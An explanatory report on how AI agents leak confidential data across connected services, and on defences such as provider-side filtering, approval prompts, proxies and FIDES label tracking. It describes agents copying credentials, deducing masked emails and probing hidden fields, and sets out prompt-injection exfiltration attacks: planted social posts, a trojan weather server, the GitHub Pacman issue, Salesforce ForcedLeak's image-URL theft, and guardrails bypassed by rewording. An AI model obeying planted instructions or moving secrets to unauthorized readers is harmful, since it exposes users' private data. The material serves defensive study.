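The last column matters most for Dana's case, because the headline rates of 11.5 to 41.3% include copying from one file to another on the same server, which that server could in principle check by itself. Across the five models, the agent read a credential from one server and wrote it through another in 332 of the 642 runs with any copying. That is about half of those runs and 17% of all runs in these workspaces. These counts include tasks that required copying. Li and colleagues do not report a separate rate for policy-violating copying between servers, but their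 breakdown by type of task gives a partial answer. For GPT-5.4, 14 of the 39 policy-violating runs came from tasks that move web content into local files or databases, and so from one server to another. In runs of that type where the model could have left credentials out, it copied them two-thirds of the time. It never copied avoidable credentials when the task was to work from one set of files to another.

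In one of these runs, the user asked the agent to make sure a database was "in sync" with a team directory on an internal web page. The page listed people's API keys, and the agent wrote two of them into the database. Li and colleagues count this as a violation, although the database already had a table of API keys, so a user might have wanted them copied. They labelled any task without an explicit instruction to transfer data as not needing the credentials, and they accept that this makes the rate an upper bound. Two outside annotators who later applied the same labelling rules agreed with each other on 138 of the 147 tasks.

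Exact matching, by contrast, undercounts leaks because it misses paraphrases and encoded text. The researchers had another language model examine 150 runs that the string search had marked clean, and it flagged 12. None of the 12 reproduced a full credential; four exposed fragments, and eight only named the type or location of a secret. The search therefore seems to miss little when the secret is a credential. It would probably miss far more with a contract, since an agent can reveal a price in any wording.

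The researchers used synthetic tasks, ran each combination of task and workspace once per model, and tested five models that are no longer the newest. All eight servers ran inside one test system, so the experiment shows that agents carried secrets across servers, but not that the secrets reached unauthorized people.

A general privacy reminder in the agent's instructions did little, but detailed rules with examples cut GPT-5.4's policy-violation rate from 13.9% to 0.3% without hurting its work. On a comparable set of tasks, where all copying counted, the detailed rules cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 47.2% to 12.0% but MiniMax-M2.7's only from 50.9% to 26.9%. A provider can't rely on such rules, because it doesn't write the agent's instructions.

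Li and colleagues also tried a guard between the agent and its tools that removed known credentials from outgoing calls. An early version of their paper reported that a simulated guard eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models, but they withdrew that claim because they found nothing in their data or code to reproduce it. In a small live test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the web-to-local tasks only, the guard reduced copying from 79.5% of runs to 51.3%. That guard had access to every call, which neither of Dana's providers has.

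### Attacks that cross servers

An attacker can deliberately cause the agent to make this mistake. *MCP-38* lists "read-exfil chains", in which an agent reads a sensitive file with one tool and sends it out with another, and notes that "only the pattern of data flow reveals the exfiltration".

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a chain can work when every server is honest. A user asks an agent for recent social media posts about a security conference. One of the posts tells AI assistants to run a "routine diagnostic" by reading a local configuration file and emailing its contents to an outside address. The agent reads the file, which holds API keys, and sends the email. The attacker only had to publish a post. The social media service handled a search, the file tool read a file, and the email service sent a message for its own customer, all of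 which are everyday requests.

Zhao and colleagues then examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers and found that 1,062 tools (8.7%), spread over 370 servers (27.2%), could play a part in such a chain. These are counts of tools with a suitable capability, not of attacks on real users. A chain also needs a user who has connected the right combination of tools and a model that follows the planted instructions. But an attacker doesn't need to know in advance what a victim has connected, and can publish the same post for everyone.

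The service that receives the data may also be the attacker. Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, built a weather server by adding fewer than 25 lines of code to an example in MCP's official documentation. They added a tool that sends data to a free web address and a prompt that asks the agent for "personalised" advice, such as whether the user can afford a taxi in the rain. One of the researchers connected this server to Claude Desktop alongside a server for his own account at the bank Monzo. The whole setup took less than two hours. When he asked for a forecast, the agent called the bank's balance tool, then passed the balance of £1,469.36 to the weather server's tool, along with his location and the time.

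The bank's server received a valid request for a balance from an agent that the customer had authorised, so it could have stopped the theft only by refusing to give the agent the balance at all. The server that received the balance could not be relied on to block the theft, because the attacker ran it. The user had a chance to stop it, since Claude Desktop asked for approval before every call, including the one that sent the balance out. Croce and South assume that a typical user would click through these prompts, but their test cannot confirm this because the researcher running it knew what the attacker's server did. MCP makes such prompts optional, so another client could have made all the calls without asking.

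## What a single provider can still enforce

Separate checks at Dana's two providers can stop the leak only by also stopping some harmless work, as the impossibility proof shows. The practical question is how much harmless work they stop. A provider can refuse a read, return only part of what the agent asked for, refuse a write, or hold a call until a person approves it.

### Refusing the read

Dana's file service can tell her agent from her browser because the agent's token identifies the client. It could let Dana open the contract herself and refuse the same request from any agent. The text then never enters the model's context through the file service, so the agent cannot post it in the channel, email it, or pass it to a service the file company doesn't know about. This works whether the leak would have come from a mistake or a prompt injection.

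The drawback is that the agent can't answer Dana's private questions about the contract, compare it with last year's, or remind her when it expires. She may get around this by downloading the file and pasting it into the agent's window, where the file company has no control. Someone also has to decide which files to mark, and will probably miss some that matter.

Google's narrower Drive scope, which covers only the files a person uses with an application, gives the user a similar choice. It would protect Dana's other files from a prompt injection but not the contract, because she would have picked that file to get her update.

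### Returning less

The file service could instead return the contract without its pricing schedule. The agent could still tell the channel that the deal is nearly done, but it would have no discount to repeat.

This works best when the data is divided into fields. If the company stored each contract as a record with separate entries for supplier, status, signing date and price, it could drop the price from every response to an agent. Dana's contract is in ordinary prose, so the company would have to search it for anything that looks like a price term, and the search might miss a clause about late delivery. Millstone and colleagues make the same distinction in their work on filtering tool calls: removing a whole field guarantees that the value is absent from that response, while masking patterns in free text is only a best effort.

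Missing text can also produce wrong answers. Suppose Dana privately asks whether the contract changes the price for late delivery. The agent reads the shortened copy, finds nothing, and tells her no. Millstone and colleagues warn that an agent may treat a filtered view as complete, but that a notice about missing material reveals that protected material exists. Dana can open the contract anyway, so the notice seems worth including in her case.

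### Refusing the write

The chat company knows who can read each channel (the set M) but not who may open the file (the set R), so it can't check the policy's condition, M ⊆ R, directly. But the agent opens files with Dana's token, so Dana belongs to R for every file it reads. A message that only Dana can read therefore satisfies the policy whichever file it came from. If anyone else can read the message, the company can't tell whether it complies.

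A rule about recipients can therefore guarantee this policy only if it stops an agent from writing to anyone except its own user. Dana's agent could leave a draft in her private notes for her to read and copy into the channel. This is reasonable for someone who posts two updates a week, but the rule would prevent an agent from answering a team's questions in a shared channel.

Looser rules about recipients stop some leaks. The chat company could bar agents from channels with members outside Dana's employer. This would stop the leak if Sam is a contractor but not if Sam is an employee, and it would also block every harmless update to a client. A list of approved channels would help against an attacker who wants the text sent somewhere unusual, but it wouldn't stop this leak because Dana would have approved the project channel herself.

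A provider could restrict content by capping the length of a post. A 300-character limit would stop an agent from pasting in the whole contract, but it would also block meeting notes and still let the pricing sentence through.

### Asking a person

The chat service could hold the post and ask Dana to approve it, showing her the exact words and the names of everyone in the channel. She has read the contract, so she may notice the problem. But the service can't show her that the sentence comes from a file Sam isn't allowed to open, which is what she most needs to know.

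The approval must also be hard for the agent to tamper with. Millstone and colleagues require that the request reach the approver through a channel the agent cannot read or forge, that approval release only the exact call the person reviewed, and that the call fail if nobody answers in time. A chat company could meet the first requirement by sending the request to Dana's phone.

If people must approve every post and 20 in every 1,000 are leaks, they have to read 980 harmless requests to have a chance of catching the leaks. Millstone and colleagues expect tired approvers to start approving requests without checking them properly, and treat a rising number of requests as a reason to review the policy. An agent that works overnight would also stop at its first post and wait until morning. Asking only about channels with outside members would cut the number of requests, but would miss Sam if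 he is an employee.

### When one provider receives both calls

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can open an "issue" (a bug report or request) on most public repositories, and developers propose changes through "pull requests". An agent can read repositories, open issues and create pull requests through GitHub's MCP server. GitHub therefore receives both the request to read private data and the request that makes it public.

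Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed that this is not enough to prevent a leak. The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. Playing the attacker, they posted an issue on the game that contained instructions for AI agents. The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories, and opened a pull request on the public game that included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

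| Agent's call | Repository | Why GitHub accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the open issues | Public | Anyone may read them |
| Read private project data | Private | It belongs to the user |
| Open a pull request | Public | The user may propose changes there |

The attack did not exploit a bug in the server. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server uses the user's account, so the agent could reach whatever the user could. A token limited to the Pacman repository would have stopped the second call. Claude Desktop's approval prompts are another defence, but Invariant Labs note that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

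GitHub received all three calls and could have refused the last one, so Invariant Labs' conclusion that GitHub alone could not fix the problem with changes to its server seems too strong. Invariant Labs' own remedy compares the repository names in an agent's calls and limits the agent to one repository per session, which requires no more information than GitHub had. In the demonstration, this rule would have let the agent read the public issue but stopped it from opening anything private.

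Such a rule would block some ordinary work on GitHub. For example, a developer who asks an agent to update a library and the application that uses it needs two repositories in one task. GitHub would also have to decide which calls to group together, because MCP no longer has sessions. If it grouped calls by token and time, reading a private repository in the morning could block a bug fix to a public one in the afternoon.

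### Why both calls do not reveal what the model passed on

A less disruptive rule would refuse a public write only when it contains private text. GitHub has an advantage over Dana's chat company here because it stores the private files and could compare them with the pull request. The comparison would catch word-for-word copying.

But GitHub cannot see what the model does between the two calls, so a comparison would miss anything the model reworded. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an agent under an attacker's influence can encode secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub also cannot tell whether a sentence about moving to South America came from a private file or from the user's own request.

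Even if text in a public write matches text from an earlier private read, GitHub can't tell whether the write is a leak. Companies often publish code that began in a private repository, and a deliberate release uses the same calls as a theft. So GitHub can exactly enforce "no public write after a private read", which is a rule about calls, but it can only guess whether a write breaks the rule "no private information in public writes".

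### What GitHub has changed since

In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began scanning agents' calls to public repositories through its remote MCP server. If a call contains a recognisable secret, such as an access key, GitHub blocks it unless the user chooses to go ahead. GitHub acknowledged that this won't stop leaks of other information, and it would not have stopped the leak of the salary in the Pacman pull request.

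That December, GitHub (2025) changed its server to strip invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default. This removes instructions that a human reader couldn't see, but leaves those in visible English. In public repositories, an optional "lockdown mode" also withholds content written by anyone without push access, meaning permission to change the code directly. An agent that requests an outsider's issue gets an error, and the server omits outsiders' comments from the lists it returns.

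Lockdown mode would have stopped the Pacman attack, because the agent would never have received the planted issue. It would also have interfered with the user's harmless request if the other open issues came from strangers, as bug reports on public software usually do. GitHub recommends considering an exception for workflows that sort incoming issues, detect spam or build public dashboards, provided they have other safety controls. Lockdown mode also doesn't prevent leaks that involve no attacker, such as when a user asks for a public summary of recent work and the agent includes a detail from a private repository.

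The check on authors has had faults. According to Aikido (2026), versions of the server up to 1.0.2 could wrongly identify who had push access and let an outsider's text through. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) describes a later fault in which servers shared by several users ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. If that user's token expired, the protection failed completely. GitHub has fixed both faults.

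GitHub then launched Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent inside GitHub's own automation system in response to repository events, such as a new issue. Levi reported in *GitLost* in July 2026 that the security company Noma had reproduced the Pacman pattern there. The workflow in Noma's test could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and could post public comments. An ordinary-looking issue led the agent to fetch a private file and publish its contents. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by rewording their request. So a defence that depended on the model's refusal failed even though GitHub ran both the agent and the service.

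A provider can restrict what an agent reaches without relying on the model's judgement. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes settings that limit which repositories a workflow can read and whose content it receives. According to GitHub's reference page, workflows in public repositories see only approved content by default, but the list of allowed repositories defaults to all of them. A workflow that answers public issues with public comments should probably have no access to anything private. With that limit, the agent in Noma's test would have had no private file to publish even if it followed the planted instructions, but it also could not have used internal documentation to give a better answer.

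### Salesforce and the list of trusted addresses

Salesforce sells software that stores a company's customer records, along with Agentforce, a set of AI agents that work on those records. In July 2025, Noma found a way to steal data from Agentforce and named the flaw ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's first disclosure.

The attack started from a public web form through which potential customers, or "leads", send in their details. The form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, enough for a long set of instructions. The rest went as follows:

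1. The attacker submits the form, and Salesforce stores the instructions in the customer database as part of a lead.
2. Days or weeks later, an employee asks Agentforce to look at the lead and reply to its questions.
3. The agent follows the planted text, collects the email addresses of other leads, and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains the stolen data.
4. The employee's screen tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

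Salesforce already let its pages load images only from a list of approved sites. One domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5.

Salesforce took back the domain, then restricted where agents may send output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports Salesforce's statement that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted URLs. On 8 September 2025, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted URLs that each customer's administrators control. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), it called the list a "defense-in-depth control" against data leaving after a successful prompt injection.

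Salesforce's fix limits the addresses the agent can send data to, and it works without tracking where the text came from. The agent may still follow planted instructions and read the other leads, but it can't send those leads to an address that isn't on the approved list. Salesforce can apply this limit to images and links because it runs both the agent and the database. Dana's file company has no control over the addresses her agent contacts.

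The rule blocks every useful link that nobody has listed. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that administrators had to add all the outside domains their agents needed or face disruption. A newer product, Agentforce Coworker, removes web addresses from its answers by default. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives the example of an administrator adding Google's document site to the list so that Coworker can show links to Google documents.

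Data can still leak through a trusted domain. Willison (2026) describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman, which allowed images from that same Google site. The site also hosts Google Forms, which saves whatever anyone submits, so a planted email made the assistant send private messages to a form the attacker had created. This happened in a different product, but any list of whole domains has the same weakness when strangers can create pages on a listed domain.

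An agent may also have ways to send data out that the list doesn't cover. In April 2026 the security company Capsule disclosed an attack on Agentforce that began with the same kind of public form and sent customer records out by email. Capsule found no limit on the amount of data the agent would send. Claw Times reports that Salesforce then fixed the specific case and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions. Salesforce thus restricted which web addresses agents could send data to but relied on approval for email, perhaps because a sales agent constantly has to write to new people whom no administrator could list in advance.

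### A test of filtering one call at a time

Most evidence about these controls comes from single attacks. In August 2026, Millstone and colleagues published a larger test of a system they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). They work at Redpanda, which runs a production version of the system, so they have a stake in the result. However, they released their prototype, transcripts and analysis code.

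OBPE is a proxy between the agent and its tools. It can refuse a call, hold it for approval, narrow the request, drop records or fields from the response, or mask parts of the text. The data owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent can get. A second policy for a particular agent can only reduce this, so the agent's builder cannot grant it anything the data owner has withheld. The prototype judges each call without a history of earlier ones, so a provider could apply much the same rules inside its own API.

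The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 71 tasks written for mock versions of Jira, which tracks software work, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. Each of 17 combinations of model and set-up ran every task three times, for a total of 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, all four models received six written rules about handling data, and half of the runs also used the proxy. A run failed if protected data entered the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

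| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent fulfilled the task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful result | 22.0% | 58.9% |

In most of the failures behind the 57.6%, the agent received data that should have been withheld under the policy but seldom repeated an exact value in its answer, so the figure is not a rate of leaks to outsiders. By the same measure, the private answer about Dana's contract would also count as a failure. The proxy does well on this measure because it withholds data from the agent, which only helps when the agent doesn't need the data.

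Some groups of tasks were variations on one scenario, so the researchers also calculated the results with each scenario weighted equally. With this weighting, the proxy cut failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and raised safe and useful results by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). A language model judged whether each result was useful. With a second judge, the gain in safe and useful results was 19.1 points.

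Part of the fall in completed tasks was deliberate, because the policy refused ten tasks and held two for approval, and the scoring counted all twelve as unfulfilled. On the 54 tasks where the proxy trimmed the request or response, the agents fulfilled 71.7%, and on the five it left unchanged they fulfilled 90.0%. The researchers chose tasks in which the policy would usually have to act, so these figures don't predict how often the policy would interfere with everyday work.

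In a test that added controls for Claude Sonnet in stages, controls on whole records (refusing a call, narrowing a search or dropping rows) left 46.7% of runs free of failures. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, masking values and limiting writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in free text raised it to 100%. A provider that only decided which records an agent could open would have left failures in more than half of the runs.

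In the 1,065 runs with the full proxy, four answers still contained an exact protected email address, although none had entered the model's context. The agents had worked the addresses out from a person's visible name and the organisation's usual address format, sometimes while explaining that they couldn't disclose them. The discount in Dana's contract could leak in the same way. If the file service removed "12 per cent" but left a normal price of £50,000 and a late-delivery price of £44,000, the agent could calculate it.

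In another run, the agent searched on an email field that the proxy hid from it and read the number of matches. A search for a partner company's domain matched two records, and searches for two names matched one each. The proxy had removed the addresses from the response, but the service behind it still searched them. The automatic check recorded no failure because no protected value had appeared anywhere. A provider could round the counts or refuse searches on hidden fields, though Millstone and colleagues note that a blanket ban would also break legitimate rules that filter records by a hidden field. They did not test either defence.

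## How FIDES tracks labels through an agent's session

The client handles every result the agent receives and every call it makes, so unlike either of Dana's providers, it can tell the leak apart from the dictated post and the private answer. It can't establish noninterference from a single run, but it can use taint tracking, which attaches a label to each piece of data on arrival and copies that label onto whatever the agent derives from it.

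FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies taint tracking to the agent loop. The language model still chooses the tool calls, but ordinary code computes the labels and decides whether each call may go ahead, so a prompt injection that manipulates the model doesn't change the rules. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the model's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, that attackers can tamper only with the data that tools fetch, and that the labels are correct. For most data, though, only the service that holds it has a record of who may read it.

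### Labels for readers and writers

A FIDES label has two parts. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. The integrity part records who may have written it, either as a set of people or as "trusted" or "untrusted".

When the agent combines data from several sources, the result gets the join of their labels. For readers, the join is the intersection, because a person should be able to read the result only if they may read every source. For writers, it is the union, because anyone who wrote part of a source may have influenced the result. If one source has readers R₁ and writers W₁, and another has R₂ and W₂, then

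(R₁, W₁) ⊔ (R₂, W₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, W₁ ∪ W₂).

Suppose Lee and the supplier wrote the contract, which Dana and Lee may read, and Sam wrote a budget, which Dana and Sam may read. Only Dana may read a comparison of the two documents, and its possible writers are Lee, the supplier and Sam. With the simpler integrity labels, one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

These labels form a lattice ordered by restrictiveness. Any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The lattice's least restrictive label, "trusted, readable by everyone", is the default for Dana's own request, so anything she types may go anywhere.

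### Carrying labels through the loop

In the simplest version, the client keeps one label for the whole context and updates it as the agent works:

1. A tool returns a result, with a label on the whole result or on separate fields.
2. The client joins that label to the context's label.
3. Whatever the model writes next inherits the context's label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped it.
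4. When the model requests a call, the client compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool. It makes the call only if they satisfy the policy.
5. The result of the call gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

The context's label can only become more restrictive. Once the contract is in the context, everything the model writes is labeled as readable only by Dana and Lee, even an unrelated lunch invitation.

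Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article by the FIDES team, gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written. After the agent reads both emails, its text has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the client won't let it reply to Marco unsupervised. The client also blocks an unsupervised reply to Priya, even one thanking her for her own figures. Researchers call this problem label creep.

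### Hiding data in variables

FIDES reduces label creep by keeping restricted data out of the context until the model needs it. When a tool result arrives, the client checks whether adding each part would make the context's label more restrictive. If so, it stores that part in its own memory as a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, so the context's label doesn't change.

The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the client substitutes the content before making the call. If a user asks the agent to send her three newest emails to a colleague, the model can do this without reading them. The decision to send is then trusted, although the text of the emails is not, and a policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

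For tasks that depend on the contents of the hidden text, FIDES has two more tools. One puts a variable's contents into the model's context, which also raises the context's label. The other sends a question about the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable whose label reflects everything the isolated model read. This arrangement follows the "Dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

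The model that plans the task can also limit the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software running the isolated model then blocks any other output, and FIDES records the type of answer in the label. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The agent asks the isolated model whether there is a request, reads the one-word answer, then has the isolated model extract the details into another variable for the calendar tool. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could cause a wrong answer, but couldn't use the yes-or-no answer to pass an instruction to the planning model.

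A policy may accept short answers of this kind in places where it would refuse free text. This is riskier for secrets than for prompt injection. The join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't record how many questions the agent has asked. Seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any whole-number discount from 0 to 99 per cent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, also object that on a given run, nobody can tell whether a short value that passed the check was a harmless exception or a real leak. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their experiments.

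### Two policies and their combinations

The trusted-action policy allows a call with real consequences, such as a payment, only if untrusted data has not influenced the decision to make the call. The readers policy allows a call that sends data out only if everyone at the destination may read the data, the earlier condition M ⊆ R.

The readers policy doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because an attacker can make the agent send data only to people who could already read it. The trusted-action policy doesn't protect Dana from the consequences of her own request. A client can require both policies, or accept a call that satisfies either one. Costa and colleagues describe the more permissive option as a form of robust declassification, meaning a deliberate release of restricted data that an attacker can't trigger. They reason that if the agent breaks the readers policy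 in a trusted context, the user probably meant it to.

### Dana's post with labels

Suppose Dana's client uses the full FIDES design and applies the readers policy to posts. When she asks for an update on the supplier deal, the following happens:

1. Her request enters the context as trusted and readable by everyone.
2. The model asks to read the contract, and the client makes the call.
3. The contract arrives with the readers {Dana, Lee}. The client stores it as a variable and gives the model the variable's name.
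4. The model asks the isolated model for a two-sentence update. The answer, which includes the pricing sentence, goes into a second variable with the readers {Dana, Lee}.
5. The model asks to post the second variable in the project channel, whose readers are {Dana, Lee, Sam}. Sam is not in {Dana, Lee}, so the client refuses.

The same client allows the private answer because only Dana receives it, and it allows the dictated post because the sentence comes from her request. It can also handle a session in which Dana dictates the sentence from a press release and asks a private question about the contract. No combination of the two companies' verdicts could distinguish that session from the leak. As long as the contract stays in a variable, the dictated sentence keeps the label of her request, and the client allows the post. If the model reads the contract into its own context before it posts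 the sentence, the client refuses the post.

The outcome is different under the permissive combination:

| How the agent uses the contract | Decision to post | Readers of the text | Readers policy alone | Either policy is enough | Both policies required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract counts as trusted | Trusted | Dana, Lee | Stops | Allows | Stops |
| The contract counts as untrusted, and the model opens it | Untrusted | Dana, Lee | Stops | Stops | Stops |
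| The contract counts as untrusted, and only the isolated model reads it | Trusted | Dana, Lee | Stops | Allows | Stops |

In their experiments, Costa and colleagues used the permissive combination for emails, direct messages and channel posts, and required both policies only for the tool that adds people to calendar events. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel also allows any post from a trusted context before it compares the readers. Either setup could let Dana's agent post the pricing sentence, because Dana asked for the update. The permissive rule treats her request as consent to the disclosure, but she didn't know the update would quote the contract. A client meant to catch honest mistakes needs either the readers policy alone or both policies.

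### Explicit secrecy

An outsider can learn a secret without receiving a copy of it. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues compare two short programs in which h is secret and l is public. The program "l := h + 1" computes l directly from h, which is an explicit flow. The program "if h then l := 1 else l := 0" never copies h, but anyone who reads l learns whether h was true, which is an implicit flow. Taint trackers generally follow explicit flows and ignore implicit ones. Schoepe and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap, especially when an attacker writes the program, but argue that ignoring implicit flows makes taint tracking far more practical.

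Costa and colleagues show that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy. Take one particular sequence of steps that the agent might follow, and let g be the effect of that sequence on the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on everything public,

for every sequence the agent could follow. Noninterference is stricter because it lets the sequence itself change with the secret and still requires the same public result.

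The thumbs-up that Dana's agent adds only if the contract has a penalty clause is an implicit flow. If her client doesn't apply the readers policy to reactions, the agent follows one of two sequences of steps, with or without the thumbs-up. Neither sequence copies anything from the contract, so both satisfy explicit secrecy, but Sam can still learn about the clause. The client could prevent this by treating a reaction as a message, since the decision to react also has a label. Other choices would remain visible, such as whether the agent looks something up on a public website, and the guarantee doesn't cover timing.

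Read literally, the formal guarantee is also narrower than the label checks. It treats the arguments of each call as part of the fixed sequence, so it constrains only what tools do with stored data. The checks also catch text that the model copies out of its context.

Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because they think noninterference would restrict agents too much. In effect, once an agent had used a tool that might read a secret, it could no longer use any tool that might write something public. The Chinese Wall model has much the same drawback.

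Garby and colleagues show that this drawback can be smaller when a program can separate its conversations. They designed a small programming language for agents, LLMBDA, in which every value has a label and a program can copy a conversation, use the copy and discard it. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language and checked the proof by computer. Their version ignores whether a program finishes, which can reveal a little information. On a set of simulated banking tasks, an agent written in LLMBDA resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as an agent using CaMeL with CaMeL's policy checks switched off. In CaMeL, the model writes its plan as a program before it reads any data. The attacks try to make an agent do the wrong thing, so the results don't show how much ordinary sharing between services LLMBDA would prevent.

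### The 2025 results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack. They ran each task with every attack in its setting and averaged the results over five runs. The attacks were prompt injections written with knowledge of the agent's tools. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the agent had better labels than a real client could expect.

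With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. Against FIDES without checks, 21 succeeded, because the model could still open hidden text and obey it. With checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. These counts follow a manual review that removed some successes the benchmark had recorded, such as calls that the agent attempted but the policy blocked. They also exclude attacks that only changed the agent's wording, such as an instruction to praise a tourist sight, which FIDES does not try to stop.

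The checks made the agents less useful. The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when no attack was present.

| Model and agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
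| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with checks completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, a reasoning model. FIDES did not have this advantage in the travel setting, where the policies let an agent use many tools after reading untrusted text. The basic agent could still use those tools, while FIDES lost tasks because the model, especially GPT-4o, mishandled the variables. Compared with the basic agent without checks, FIDES with checks completed 34 points fewer tasks with GPT-4o and 23 points fewer with o1.

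Some of the failures were intended, since many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and carry out its instructions, which is the behavior a prompt injection exploits. The agent also completed some tasks by luck. In one, it had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model judged by the amount and happened to be right.

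The counts of successful attacks are now mostly of historical interest. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two newer models, including Fable 5, on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a similar attack, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. But the test used only 20 pairs of task and attack for each model and set-up, and Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks while under attack. In the runs with a gateway, which checked each call outside the model, the two models still attempted seven calls that the attacker wanted, including payments. The benchmark also reveals little about Dana's leak, which needs no attacker. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data and did not hide data for being confidential.

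### Fewer questions for the user

The comparison with an unprotected agent is not quite fair, because many products ask the user to approve every call that has consequences. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up by several of the researchers behind FIDES, therefore counted approvals. In their experiments, the basic agent asked for approval before every consequential call, and the agents with labels asked only when a call broke a policy. The researchers assumed that the user would approve every such call in a successful task with no attack, and would reject any that came from an attack. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES in which the model knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

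| Agent | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA has to justify opening a hidden variable and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data, which marks it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten resulting actions separately.

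The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed three times as many approvals. It also cost more, at about 3.9 US cents for a banking task on GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 for FIDES and 0.4 for the basic labelled agent. The overhead can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of FIDES adapted to that work added 29.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the unprotected agent used, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step. The equivalent version of CaMeL added 1.88 times as many.

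Endorsement changes only the integrity label. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users widen a document's set of permitted readers in the same way, but decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate usually depends on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each call, so Dana would see a prompt before the update reaches the channel. Her client can make that prompt more informative than the chat service could, because it has a record that the text came from the contract and that Sam can't open it. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams lists the users who would gain access, but it prompts the user only when the context is untrusted.

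### Labels that only tighten

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in checks that use only the labels that exist before a call. For example, a tool might read a confidential ledger and email it to someone in a single call. When the agent requests that call, the ledger's label has not yet reached the client, so the check passes. APPA lets a tool declare in advance how its result will restrict the context's label, and checks the call as if that result had already arrived. If a tool has no such declaration, APPA treats the label of its result as unknown until a later check needs it.

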